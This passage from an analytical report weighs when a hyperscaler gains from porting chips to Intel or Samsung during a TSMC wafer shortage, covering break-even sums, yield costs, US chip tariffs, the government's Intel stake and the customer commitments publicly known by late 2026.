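The net value is what the accelerator is worth to the buyer minus everything it costs to make and run, including memory and packaging. "Extra" accelerators are those the buyer would otherwise have gone without. If HBM or packaging limits the buyer's output, $q$ is zero and no shortage is long enough to justify the cost of a second foundry.

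Suppose the fixed cost is $600 million, the lead time is 30 months, and the second foundry then supplies 20,000 extra accelerators a month with a net value of $10,000 each. The monthly gain is $200 million, so the buyer recovers its fixed cost after three months of supply, in month 33. All four inputs are assumptions, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Months to recover the fixed cost | Break-even month |
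|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 33 |
| Fixed cost of $1.2 billion | 6 | 36 |
| Fixed cost of $300 million | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| 10,000 accelerators a month | 6 | 36 |
| Net value of $5,000 each | 6 | 36 |
| Lead time of 15 months | 3 | 18 |
| Lead time of 45 months | 3 | 48 |
| $1.2 billion, 10,000 a month and $5,000 each | 24 | 54 |

Doubling the fixed cost delays break-even by three months, as much as a three-month delay at the foundry would. For a buyer this size, an accurate lead time is worth much more than an accurate quote for the design work.

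On a small order of 2,000 accelerators a month, the buyer gains only $20 million a month and needs 30 months of deliveries to recover its cost, so the shortage has to last five years for a second foundry to pay off. A company that needs so few chips should almost never pay for a second version of the same chip.

Retaliation by TSMC would also have a limited effect. If TSMC withheld 1,000 accelerators' worth of wafers a month for as long as the shortage lasted, the buyer would lose $300 million during the wait and break even in month 35. To delay break-even by a year, TSMC would have to withhold about 5,000 accelerators' worth a month.

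On these assumptions, a hyperscaler that signs in December 2026 gets its first chips in June 2029 and breaks even in September 2029. Investors expect TSMC's supply to catch up in 2029 or 2030, so the hyperscaler has close to an even chance of profiting. One that signed in the middle of 2025 would have chips at the start of 2028 and a much better chance of profiting from them.

### When nobody knows how long the shortage will last

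The rule gives how long a shortage must last for a second foundry to be worth its cost. Signing can make sense even if the buyer thinks a shortage that long is unlikely, because the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain.

Suppose the shortage will last either 24 months or 48. If it lasts 24, the buyer loses its $600 million. If it lasts 48, the buyer gets 18 months of extra accelerators worth $3.6 billion, for a profit of $3 billion. Signing is profitable on average if the chance of a 48-month shortage is above one in six. If the second foundry has only a 50% chance of delivering, that threshold rises to one in three.

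A hyperscaler can sensibly sign with a second foundry while believing that the shortage will probably be over before its chips arrive. Outsiders may take such a deal as a forecast that the shortage will last, which may be the most common misreading of these deals.

Take-or-pay terms make a second foundry much harder to justify. If getting out of the contract costs $2 billion on top of the $600 million, the buyer loses $2.6 billion in the short shortage and still makes $3 billion in the long one, assuming the foundry delivers. The buyer then needs at least a 46% chance of the long shortage to break even. Whether the buyer and the foundry can agree therefore depends more on who pays for an idle fab than on the cost of the design.

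### How yield and power change the sum

The cost of a working die is the wafer price $W$ divided by the number of working dies, which is the number of candidates $N$ multiplied by the yield $Y$:

$$C = \frac{W}{N \times Y}$$

The table applies the simple yield formula to a $25,000 wafer. The last column assumes an 8 cm² die with enough spare cores that only defects in 2 cm² of it are fatal.

| Defects per cm² ($D_0$) | 1 cm² die | 8 cm² die, no spares | 8 cm² die, spare cores |
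|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $43 | $870 | $480 |
| 0.2 | $48 | $1,930 | $580 |
| 0.3 | $53 | $4,310 | $710 |
| 0.4 | $58 | $9,580 | $870 |

A challenger with more defects than TSMC has to charge less per wafer to match its cost per working die. If $D_0$ is the defect density at TSMC and $D_1$ the density at the challenger, the price that matches is

$$W_1 = W \times e^{-A \times (D_1 - D_0)}$$

where $A$ is the area in which a defect is fatal. With 0.1 defects at TSMC and 0.3 at the challenger, the discount has to be 18% for the small die, 33% for the large die with spares and 80% for the large die without them. Samsung's reported $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer is a third below TSMC's reported price, so it would just make up for a gap of that size on a well-protected accelerator die. It would be a bargain for a phone chip.

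For a buyer short of accelerators, though, the cost of a die matters little. In the column with spare cores, going from 0.1 to 0.3 defects adds $230 to the cost of a die, against a net value of $10,000 for the accelerator. The bigger loss is that the same wafers produce a third fewer working dies. Making 20,000 single-die accelerators a month takes about 380 wafers at 0.1 defects and 570 at 0.3. Without spare cores, it takes 3,400 at 0.3. A foundry can agree to charge only for working dies and so bear the cost of poor yield, but the customer still gets fewer chips.

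Weaker performance per watt reduces the benefit of a second foundry more. Suppose an accelerator does $40,000 worth of work over its life and costs $30,000 to make and run, for a net value of $10,000. If a data centre's power supply is fixed and the second foundry's version does 10% less work with the same power, the work is worth $36,000 and the net value falls to $6,000. The buyer then needs five months of deliveries to recover the cost of adding the second foundry. If the version did 25% less work, its net value would be zero, and even a permanent shortage wouldn't justify using it.

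### What a second foundry is worth after the shortage

The usual commercial argument for a second source is bargaining power: a customer with a real alternative might hold TSMC's prices down.

Most hyperscalers would save little from lower wafer prices. To recover $600 million over three years from a 5% price cut, a customer has to spend $4 billion a year on wafers, which buys about 160,000 at $25,000 each. A cloud company that makes a million accelerators a year, each with two large dies, needs just under 40,000 wafers a year if the dies have spare cores and the defect density is 0.1 per square centimeter. Apple and Nvidia could save enough on price alone, but a cloud company probably couldn't on its own chips.

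A threat to leave TSMC is also weakest during a shortage, when TSMC can immediately sell the wafers to another customer. The threat may still help a customer argue for a larger allocation, and it doesn't require a finished chip. Studying another foundry's process design kit (PDK) and running test chips costs a small fraction of a full port. Some customers may therefore be evaluating Intel and Samsung only to bargain with TSMC.

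Insurance against a crisis over Taiwan is a better reason, though its value is hard to estimate. A blockade or war could stop most of the world's supply of accelerators, and any that still arrived would be worth far more than usual. If their net value rose to $100,000 each, 20,000 a month for a year would be worth $24 billion, and a 2.5% chance of such a crisis during the contract would cover the $600 million cost. Many people who follow Taiwan would put the chance higher.

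A second foundry protects a hyperscaler in a crisis only if it is already producing the hyperscaler's chips, because porting a design takes years. Even then, the accelerators would still need HBM, substrates and packaging, much of which comes from Asia. Intel's American fabs offer better protection than Samsung's factories in South Korea, which could be caught up in the same conflict. TSMC's Arizona fabs also offer some protection without a new design, so a hyperscaler that cares mainly about this risk might do better to ask TSMC for wafers from there.

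### US tariffs on chips

If the US government taxed chips made in Taiwan, a US foundry would have an advantage even without a shortage. But the current tariff gives hyperscalers almost no incentive to use one.

On 14 January 2026, President Trump signed Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), which put a 25% duty on a narrow class of advanced chips from the following day. It was issued under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. Supply Chain Dive names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, research, startups, the public sector and several other uses, so the duty applies mostly to chips bound for other countries. Malay Mail (2026) describes it as a key step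 in allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China.

The exemption is large but provisional. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected little of the duty on them. The proclamation required the commerce secretary to update the president on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. The department had published no such report by 27 August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, and the exemption was still in force. We can infer little from this alone, because the proclamation doesn't require the department to publish anything.

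The proclamation also describes a second phase, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in US chip production. In August, Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reported that the administration was preparing duties that could reach data-centre servers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September that the policy would be "targeted". According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariffs, while those that don't build there should expect them.

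Another set of duties, proposed in November, would exempt chips. USTR (2026), the US trade representative's office, found that 14 economies have unfair excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a duty of up to 15% for Taiwan, with an alternative of up to 25%, and plans to exempt semiconductors, computers and servers, according to SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. A hearing is due in January 2027. Chips would be exempt because Section 232 already covers them, as 안 (2026) explains in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, so a broader chip tariff could still come under that law.

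Ending the data-centre exemption would change the calculation considerably. A 25% duty on an accelerator with an import value of $30,000 is $7,500. If Intel made 20,000 accelerators a month in Arizona, the buyer would save $150 million a month in duty and recover $600 million in four months, even without a shortage. This assumes that the finished accelerators aren't imported from a packaging plant abroad. The buyer would still wait 30 months for the first chip, and the tariff, which had already changed once, would have to stay in place for that long.

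TSMC's customers would also have ways around the duty. The Commerce Department's *Fact Sheet* describes a January trade deal that lets a Taiwanese company building US chip capacity import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duty during construction, and 1.5 times the new capacity once it is finished. If TSMC planned 40,000 wafers a month in the United States, it could import 100,000 a month duty-free during construction and 60,000 afterwards. Taiwan would like those terms settled before any broader tariff begins. CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) reports that its vice-premier, 鄭麗君, said in June that until they are settled, the later the tariff comes, the better. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms that Washington has promised Taiwan's chips preferential treatment.

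TSMC already produces in Arizona, so Lutnick's rule would seem to spare it too. Such a tariff might push TSMC to build more in the United States without sending any customers to Intel.

A cloud company can also put its data centre in another country, which takes less engineering than changing foundries. In June the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud companies, estimated that a 25% tariff on data-centre chips would cost the US economy $90 billion a year. It expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association is lobbying against the tariff, so its figures deserve some doubt.

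### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total, for a 9.9% stake that made it one of Intel's largest shareholders. The government funded the purchase with $5.7 billion in unpaid grants already awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories, and $3.2 billion already awarded under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Defense Department. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

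The part of the US government's equity deal with Intel that matters most to a foundry customer is a warrant, which lets the government buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share. The government can use it within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, called this "a little bit of friction" against a sale or spin-off in CRN's *5 Things Intel’s CFO Said About US Equity Deal* (2025).

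The friction has grown with Intel's share price. The 5% warrant covers up to 240.5 million shares, according to Intel's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. At the time of the deal, Trump valued the government's holding at about $11 billion, or $25 a share, so using the warrant would have gained the government about $1.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the holding at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. At the November value, about $55 a share, the gain would be about $8.4 billion.

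This lowers the risk for a customer that Intel will sell the foundry while the customer's chip is in development. But the warrant expires in August 2030, little more than a year after a customer that signs now would receive its first chips. The announced terms also don't stop Intel from abandoning a process. A month before the deal, Intel had warned that it might halt 14A without a significant outside customer. It has since committed to 14A for its own reasons.

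A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers, according to notes and board papers from a shareholder lawsuit over the government's stake in Intel (Stan 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Intel's board had recorded that it didn't find the proposed economic terms attractive, so it may have given this argument some weight. A court will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

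A hyperscaler with antitrust cases, export licences or data-centre permits before the government could well see ordering from Intel as an easy way to earn goodwill, but the announced terms don't entitle it to anything in return. Zinsner told investors that the endorsement "helps on the margin" and that customers would come mainly for the process, the service and the capacity. The government's stake is at most a tie-breaker for a buyer that already finds the chips good enough.

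### Cheaper responses

A hyperscaler can try several other things first, and most of them work sooner than a second foundry.

**Paying TSMC in advance** needs no new chip design. If a buyer lends TSMC $1 billion for two years at a cost of 5% a year, it gives up about $100 million, which it recovers if the prepayment gets it 10,000 accelerators it would otherwise have gone without. But TSMC already has more cash than it can usefully spend and is uncertain about demand in 2029, so a promise to pay for wafers that year should be worth more to it than money today. Until the new fabs open, any wafers the buyer gains come from another customer, who can make the same offer.

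**Moving only the packaging** suits a buyer that has wafers it can't package, which was probably the usual case in mid-2026. The silicon stays on its TSMC process, so the buyer avoids porting the whole design. It still has to redesign and retest the package, and it may have to change the contacts and links at the edges of the die. The move is easiest before tape-out, and it produces more accelerators only while HBM is available.

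**Less demanding chips** are easier to move to Intel or Samsung. Server CPUs, network chips and the parts of an accelerator that handle its external connections can all be made as small dies, which yield well on an immature process. Each wafer of CPUs moved from TSMC could free a wafer for about 50 accelerator dies, if TSMC lets the buyer keep the capacity. TSMC might give it to another customer, so the buyer should get a written commitment before moving anything. The buyer still pays for a new design, but a smaller one, and it learns how the foundry performs on a product that can be late without serious harm. For a company that expects to want a second foundry eventually, this seems the best place to start.

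**Staying on an older process** costs almost nothing if the buyer keeps ordering last year's chip. By TSMC's comparisons, 5 nm chips use about 1.4 times as much power as 3 nm chips at the same speed. The extra power use is tolerable where power is plentiful but expensive elsewhere. The supply of 5 nm chips is also shrinking because TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work.

**Buying finished accelerators** from Nvidia or AMD moves the buyer up to its supplier's place in the queue, which in Nvidia's case is close to the front. The wafers still come from TSMC, so the industry's total supply doesn't increase. The buyer pays the supplier's profit margin and may have to rewrite software, but it avoids the design cost and the 30 months.

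The price of finished accelerators also limits how much a second foundry is worth. If a hyperscaler can buy as many accelerators as it wants for $10,000 more than its own equivalent chip would cost, making one more of its own saves it only $10,000, no matter how scarce TSMC's wafers are. Making one more is worth more than that only when Nvidia and AMD are also rationing their accelerators.

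## What have hyperscalers and other chip buyers committed to so far?

By early December 2026, no hyperscaler was publicly known to have sent Intel or Samsung a finished leading-edge design. Since the wafer shortage began, the cloud companies' firm commitments to Intel have been for packaging and Intel's own server processors. In 2024, Microsoft and Amazon announced plans to have chips made on Intel's 18A process, but neither has shown one since.

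The public record probably leaves out some contracts. OnMSFT quotes Tan as saying Intel has "no plan to announce the customer unless the customer wants to announce it". A small order could easily stay secret under that policy, but a large one would be harder to hide because the prepayments and extra spending on tools would show up in Intel's accounts.

### Microsoft

On 18 November, Intel (2026) announced a wider collaboration with Microsoft on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft will use Intel's EMIB packaging for Azure chips it designs itself, making it the first company to commit publicly to the technology, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). The companies gave no price, volume or chip model, and didn't say whether Microsoft would move its existing packaging work to Intel, according to *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (金融界,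 2026). Intel's foundry head, Naga Chandrasekaran, spoke of future generations of Azure infrastructure, so the chips may still be in design.

Microsoft seems to be keeping the silicon for its Maia accelerators at TSMC. TSMC made and packaged both Maia 100 and Maia 200, according to 金融界. Microsoft released Maia 300 in October, with compute dies on N2P, an improved version of TSMC's N2. The outlet labels its article as AI-generated, so the N2P detail needs a better source, though it fits Microsoft's earlier choices. If the next Maia combines TSMC dies with Intel's EMIB packaging, Microsoft will have avoided the queue for TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

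The other half of the deal may matter more for wafers. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure* reports that it secures several years' supply of Xeon, Intel's line of server CPUs. This includes the coming generation, Diamond Rapids, which Intel makes on 18A-P according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*. So Microsoft will get leading-edge Intel silicon without porting a design. Each Xeon it installs in place of an AMD processor or one of its own Arm-based CPUs also slightly reduces demand on TSMC, which makes both. But Intel can't sell foundry customers the 18A-P capacity it has promised to Microsoft's Xeons.

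In February 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chosen a chip design to produce on Intel's 18A process. Windows Central's *Intel bags a huge fish for its new Foundry Services* reported it as an order for custom chips, but nobody named the chip. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Intel had guaranteed small volumes on 18A to Microsoft and Amazon. In October 2025 the website SemiAccurate reported that Intel would make a Maia accelerator on 18A, but in January 2026 Microsoft introduced Maia 200, which TSMC makes. The Intel order may now be for a smaller part, or it may have lapsed, but Intel hasn't made the compute dies of any Maia released so far.

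### Amazon

In September 2024, Intel and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar framework covering wafers and finished Intel products. It included a custom Xeon 6 on the older Intel 3 process and an "AI fabric chip" on 18A to carry data between accelerators. The companies also expected further designs on 18A, 18A-P and 14A, according to AWSInsider's *In Multibillion-Dollar Deal, AWS Taps Intel To Build AI Chips* (2024).

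AWS began renting out servers with custom Xeon 6 processors in August 2025, but the fabric chip hasn't appeared, at least in public. Jack Gold, an analyst quoted by Fierce Sensors at the time, expected 18A to work but pointed out that AWS could change course if it didn't.

There are two reasons to doubt that the fabric chip is in volume production. First, Tan said in November 2026 that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A, which would be odd if Amazon had been a customer since 2024. He may have meant only 18A-P, or he may count a chip that Intel helped design as a different kind of business. Second, Intel's foundry revenue from outside customers was $293 million in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of it had come from 18A wafers at $20,000 each, that would be about 5,000 wafers a month for all outside customers combined, and some of the revenue comes from US government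 work and older processes. The fabric chip is therefore probably low-volume, late or cancelled, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Google, Meta and Oracle

Google has confirmed a partnership with Intel, but it isn't a foundry deal. In April, Intel (2026) announced that the two would work together on Xeon CPUs and custom infrastructure processing units (IPUs), which take over networking and storage work from a server's main processor. *Intel, Google Deepen Collaboration for AI Infrastructure*, the announcement as reprinted in tEDmag, describes a multi-year plan that covers several generations of Xeon. The IPUs may not come from Intel's fabs, since TSMC made the first one the two companies developed together.

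In June TechSpot, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Google was considering Samsung for a key part of the TPUs it is designing with MediaTek, and was in talks with Samsung about the next Axion, its server processor. It also reported that Google was already working with Intel on packaging, and that MediaTek was helping Google negotiate with Samsung, Intel and TSMC. Google has not confirmed any of this.

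The two Samsung products make sense as first steps because Axion is a CPU and the TPU part could be a small die for external connections. Neither order would show that Google trusts Samsung to make a large compute die.

Meta has announced no foundry deal with Intel or Samsung. Broadcom helps design its MTIA accelerators, which TSMC makes, so a switch to either foundry would probably go through Broadcom. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, visited South Korea in February 2024, the president's office there said he had brought up Meta's dependence on TSMC at a volatile time and mentioned Samsung as a possible partner.

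Oracle has no chip of its own to move to another foundry. It sold its stake in Ampere, a designer of server CPUs, and said in December 2025 that designing its own chips was no longer strategic. It buys chips from Nvidia, AMD and others, so those companies decide whether to use a second foundry.

### Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Apple

Most hyperscalers buy the bulk of their accelerators from Nvidia, so an Nvidia order at Intel would matter more than an order for any cloud company's own chip. Nvidia has tested Intel's process at least twice. The Defense Department paid Nvidia and other companies to run test chips on 18A under the RAMP-C programme, which began in 2021. Intel closed out the programme in July 2026 (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*). Separately, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had tried 18A for its own chips and had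 stopped.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel and an agreement for Intel to supply custom CPUs for Nvidia's data-centre systems. The deal didn't commit Nvidia to having Intel make its GPUs.

Samsung is further along with Nvidia, though on an older process. Groq, a startup that Nvidia backs, will have Samsung make its LP30 chip at 4 nm, according to TechSpot's June report. The LP30 is for inference, or running models that are already trained. It keeps the model's data in memory on the die, so it doesn't need HBM or CoWoS packaging, which are both scarce, and each wafer Samsung makes adds to the supply of AI chips. But Groq chose Samsung in August 2023, and Nvidia didn't license Groq's technology until December 2025, so the shortage can't explain the original choice.

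AMD is a more likely example of a buyer moving because of scarcity. According to the same report, Samsung is rumoured to have won contracts for future EPYC server CPUs on its second-generation 2 nm process. The two companies have signed an agreement that goes beyond memory, but neither has confirmed an EPYC order. AMD announced in April 2025 that its next EPYC would use TSMC's N2, so a Samsung version would come later or alongside it.

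If Broadcom committed to a foundry, it would bring several buyers with it, because it helps design chips for Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Broadcom had tested wafers from Intel's 18A process and concluded that the process wasn't ready for volume production. Broadcom is still evaluating Samsung. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) describes Broadcom's 2 nm orders with Samsung as potential, and links them to how well Samsung's new Texas fab performs.

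Apple isn't a hyperscaler, but it is near the front of TSMC's queue, so any production it moves elsewhere could free wafers for others. Reports of a preliminary agreement with Intel appeared in May 2026. James (2026), in *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel*, reports that President Trump posted in June that Apple had agreed to build chips with Intel, and that neither company confirmed it. Sellers (2026), in *The Trump administration may have pushed Apple to make a chip-making deal*, gives the base M-series processors for Macs and iPads as an example of what Intel might make. A preliminary agreement is a step beyond evaluation but short of a contract, since either side can usually walk away.

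If Apple moved 15 million laptop chips a year away from TSMC, it would free roughly 42,000 TSMC wafers a year. This assumes that each chip is 1.5 cm² and that TSMC has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which gives about 360 working dies per wafer. At about 50 working accelerator dies per wafer, the freed wafers would be enough for a million accelerators with two compute dies each, if TSMC gave them all to accelerators and if packaging and HBM kept up. On these assumptions, moving a laptop chip could increase the supply of accelerators more than anything a cloud company has announced with Intel.

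### AI developers with their own chips

Press reports have named Samsung as a possible manufacturer of Anthropic's chips. Neither company has announced an order, so Anthropic is at most evaluating Samsung. Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, so it depends on those companies' choice of foundry. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing accelerators with Broadcom. Its agreement with Samsung that month was about memory.

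Elon Musk's companies have gone further with Intel. On Intel's first-quarter call, Tan confirmed a partnership with SpaceX, Tesla and the AI developer xAI on Musk's planned Terafab factory, which is to use Intel's 14A process. Tesla also has a large contract with Samsung. Mujtaba (2026) calls the partnership a win for Intel in *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel's Foundry Business*. But the factory doesn't exist yet, and xAI is unlikely to have a finished 14A design because near-final design rules came out only in the autumn.

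### Intel's unnamed customer, Socionext and the 14A list

Intel's first outside customer for 18A chose the 18A-P version. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, quotes Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan mentioning the need for "resilient supply" just before he announced the signing. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, guessed that the customer was Nvidia, Apple or one of the large cloud companies that design their own chips. He said Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all struggling to get enough CPU capacity from TSMC, so it made sense for them to get some elsewhere (凤凰网, *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户*, 2026).

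Apple looks like the most likely 18A-P customer. MacDailyNews' *Intel launches production of advanced 18A-P chip node* (2026) linked the process to a possible Apple deal in June, and a preliminary agreement in May could well have become a signed one by November. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, wrote in November 2025 that Apple was already working with the 18A-P design kit and might ship its cheapest M-series chip, made by Intel, in mid-2027. Microsoft is also possible. The EMIB agreement is separate from the 18A-P contract, as 박 notes, but Microsoft could have signed both. If the customer is Apple, the best news Intel's foundry has had this year is not direct evidence about hyperscalers.

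It is also unclear in what sense this customer is the first. In August Socionext, a Japanese company that designs custom chips for other firms, said it would use 18A-P to develop new chips. According to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026), Intel hasn't explained how the two deals differ. Socionext may have agreed only to offer its customers designs on 18A-P, in which case Intel won't make any wafers under that deal until one of them places an order.

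The September list of companies evaluating 14A is longer, but it is weaker evidence of commitment. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026), filed under "Rumor mill", reports that the investment bank Piper Sandler named the eight companies in the title. None of them had announced a commitment. Meta, Oracle and Broadcom aren't on the list. Piper Sandler thought Intel needed a main customer by early 2027 to be ready to ramp up production in 2028.

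Zuhair's *Intel Gives Rundown on 14A/18A Chips & Advanced Packaging Opportunities* reports that on the January call Intel's management expected customer commitments to come in by the second half of 2026. In May Tan still expected several, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). With a month of the year left, the publicly known commitments are one unnamed wafer customer, Socionext and Microsoft's packaging. Intel has met its expectation, though only barely if packaging doesn't count.

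The table grades each deal by the five commitment steps. No step applies where a buyer is purchasing Intel's own chips.

| Buyer | Date | Supplier | Product | Step | Confirmed by the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Feb 2024 | Intel | Unnamed chip on 18A | Contract at most; no known tape-out | Yes, in 2024 |
| Microsoft | Nov 2026 | Intel | EMIB packaging for its own Azure chips | Contract, packaging only | Yes |
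| Microsoft | Nov 2026 | Intel | Several years of Xeon CPUs | Purchase of Intel's chips | Yes |
| Amazon | Sept 2024 | Intel | AI fabric chip on 18A | Contract; no known tape-out | Yes, in 2024 |
| Amazon | Sept 2024 | Intel | Custom Xeon 6 | Purchase; in use since 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Apr 2026 | Intel | Xeon CPUs, custom IPUs | Purchase and joint design | Yes |
| Google | June 2026 | Samsung | Part of a TPU; Axion CPU | Evaluation | No |
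| Google | June 2026 | Intel | Packaging | Unclear | No |
| Nvidia | 2021–2026 | Intel | 18A test chips | Evaluation, ended | Yes (RAMP-C) |
| Groq (Nvidia-backed) | Aug 2023 | Samsung | LP30 inference chip, 4 nm | Contract or later | Yes |
| AMD | June 2026 | Samsung | EPYC CPUs, 2 nm | Evaluation; rumoured contract | No |
| Broadcom | Oct 2026 | Samsung | 2 nm chips | Evaluation | No |
| Apple | May 2026 | Intel | Possibly base M-series | Preliminary agreement | No; Trump announced it |
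| Anthropic | 2026 | Samsung | Its own chip | Evaluation at most | No |
| xAI, SpaceX and Tesla | Apr 2026 | Intel | 14A process for Terafab | Partnership; no chip yet | Yes |
| Socionext | Aug 2026 | Intel | Chips on 18A-P | Contract, terms unclear | Yes |
| Unnamed | Nov 2026 | Intel | Chip on 18A-P | Contract | By Intel only |
| Eight companies | Sept 2026 | Intel | 14A | Evaluation | No |

Announcements have been a poor guide to supply. In July 2021 Intel named Qualcomm as a customer for 20A, the process before 18A, but it dropped 20A in 2024 without selling a chip made on it. No chip from Microsoft's or Amazon's 18A plans is publicly known to be in use either. All three cases involved one foundry, Intel, during its worst years, so they shouldn't count heavily against a 2026 contract on a working process.

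### Did the shortage cause these moves?

The wafer shortage can reasonably be dated to January 2026, when TSMC said its own wafer supply was the main limit on AI, though supply was tightening before that. Most of the wafer work at Intel involving a hyperscaler, Nvidia or Broadcom began earlier. Microsoft announced its 18A chip in February 2024 and Amazon announced its own in September 2024, and Broadcom and Nvidia had both tested 18A and stepped back by the end of 2025. Large companies evidently try a second foundry even without a shortage.

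The moves since January look different. They include the Xeon agreements with Google and Microsoft, the reported talks about Axion and EPYC at Samsung, Apple's preliminary agreement, the two 18A-P deals and the EMIB contract. Four of these are for server CPUs, which were in short supply because of agentic AI. A shortage should produce this pattern, because buyers would turn to other suppliers first for the chips that are easiest to get from them.

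Intel's process also improved over the same months, which makes it harder to tell how much of buyers' renewed interest came from the shortage. Tan said in May that 18A yields were rising by 7% to 8% a month, and Shilov put them at 70% in November. A buyer that rejected 18A in 2024 might have come back in 2026 without a shortage. But interest in Samsung rose at about the same time, which a shortage at TSMC can explain and better yields at Intel can't. The comparison is imperfect because Samsung's own 2 nm process reached the market in early 2026, which could also have attracted buyers. The shortage probably led buyers to reconsider Intel, and better yields probably made them less likely to reject it again.

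The packaging shortage is probably the main reason for Microsoft's EMIB contract, because a customer that could get all the CoWoS it wanted would have much less reason to take on a new packager. The dates alone don't establish this, since TSMC was already short of CoWoS capacity in 2023, three years before Microsoft's public commitment. Intel first had to be able to offer enough capacity, and it plans to raise EMIB-T output for customers only in 2027. Cost may also have played a part, since Chandrasekaran mentioned savings for Azure customers. Wei's public welcome for EMIB-T meant that Microsoft risked little in its relationship with TSMC. A wafer shortage won't necessarily have the same effect, because moving wafers costs far more and TSMC would lose the business.

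Apple is the strongest example of a political motive. iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026) relays a report that the plan followed White House pressure during talks over chip tariffs, and Sellers mentions a possible link to a tariff exemption. Trump also announced the deal before either company did. But Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had told analysts in January that the supply of advanced nodes was limiting what Apple could ship. Apple had also begun working with Intel's design kit by late 2025, if Kuo is right. Political pressure and the chip shortage probably both played a part, and nothing public shows which mattered more.

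Political pressure is a weaker explanation for the hyperscalers. Their data-centre chips are exempt from the current tariff, and there are no comparable reports of pressure behind Microsoft's or Google's agreements. Pressure to use Intel also wouldn't send Google and AMD to Samsung, although Samsung's Texas fab might satisfy a government that wants chips made in the United States. Worry about Taiwan better explains the interest in both foundries. Nikkei Asia's sources described companies hedging against global uncertainty, and Piper Sandler listed options outside Taiwan among the reasons for interest in 14A, along with tight capacity at TSMC and Intel's better technical results. Zuckerberg's remarks in Seoul show that this worry is older than the wafer shortage.

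It is too early to see the shortage's effect on accelerators. Maia 300 came out in October 2026, but Microsoft must have chosen the chip's foundry a couple of years earlier. A hyperscaler that decided to port an accelerator when TSMC gave its warning in January has had 11 of the 30 months assumed in the break-even example. No hyperscaler has an accelerator at Intel or Samsung yet, but we would expect that whether or not the shortage is pushing buyers to move.

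Bargaining is the hardest motive to rule out, because a customer that studies 14A only to get better terms from TSMC behaves, for now, just like one that plans to use it. Any of the eight companies on Piper Sandler's list could have either motive. It will be easier to tell them apart once Intel finishes the 14A design kit and customers have to pay for masks, which a company that only wanted leverage would have no reason to do.

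## What stands between Intel Foundry and large outside orders?

A customer that pays for masks on an Intel process has to believe that the process will work and that Intel will still offer it when the chips are due a few years later. Intel has let outside customers down on both counts before.

### Two foundry businesses and a cancelled process

Intel first took outside orders in 2010, when it agreed to make chips for Achronix, a start-up, on Intel's 22 nm process. Its biggest customer win was Altera, a designer of programmable chips, which chose Intel's 14 nm process over TSMC in 2013. Altera's 14 nm chips came out late, and in 2015 Intel bought the company, so the foundry's best customer became part of Intel. In 2016, LG signed up to have phone chips made at 10 nm. Intel had planned to reach volume production on that process at around that time but did so only in 2019, and LG never sold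 a phone with such a chip. By the end of 2018, the trade press was reporting that Intel was closing the foundry business.

The 10 nm delay did most of the harm to Intel's foundry business, but two other causes still matter. Intel had built its design kits around in-house software and practices that outside engineers found hard to work with. And in 2018 it ran short of 14 nm capacity and announced that it would put Xeon and high-end PC processors first, so small foundry customers had to compete for wafers with Intel's most profitable products.

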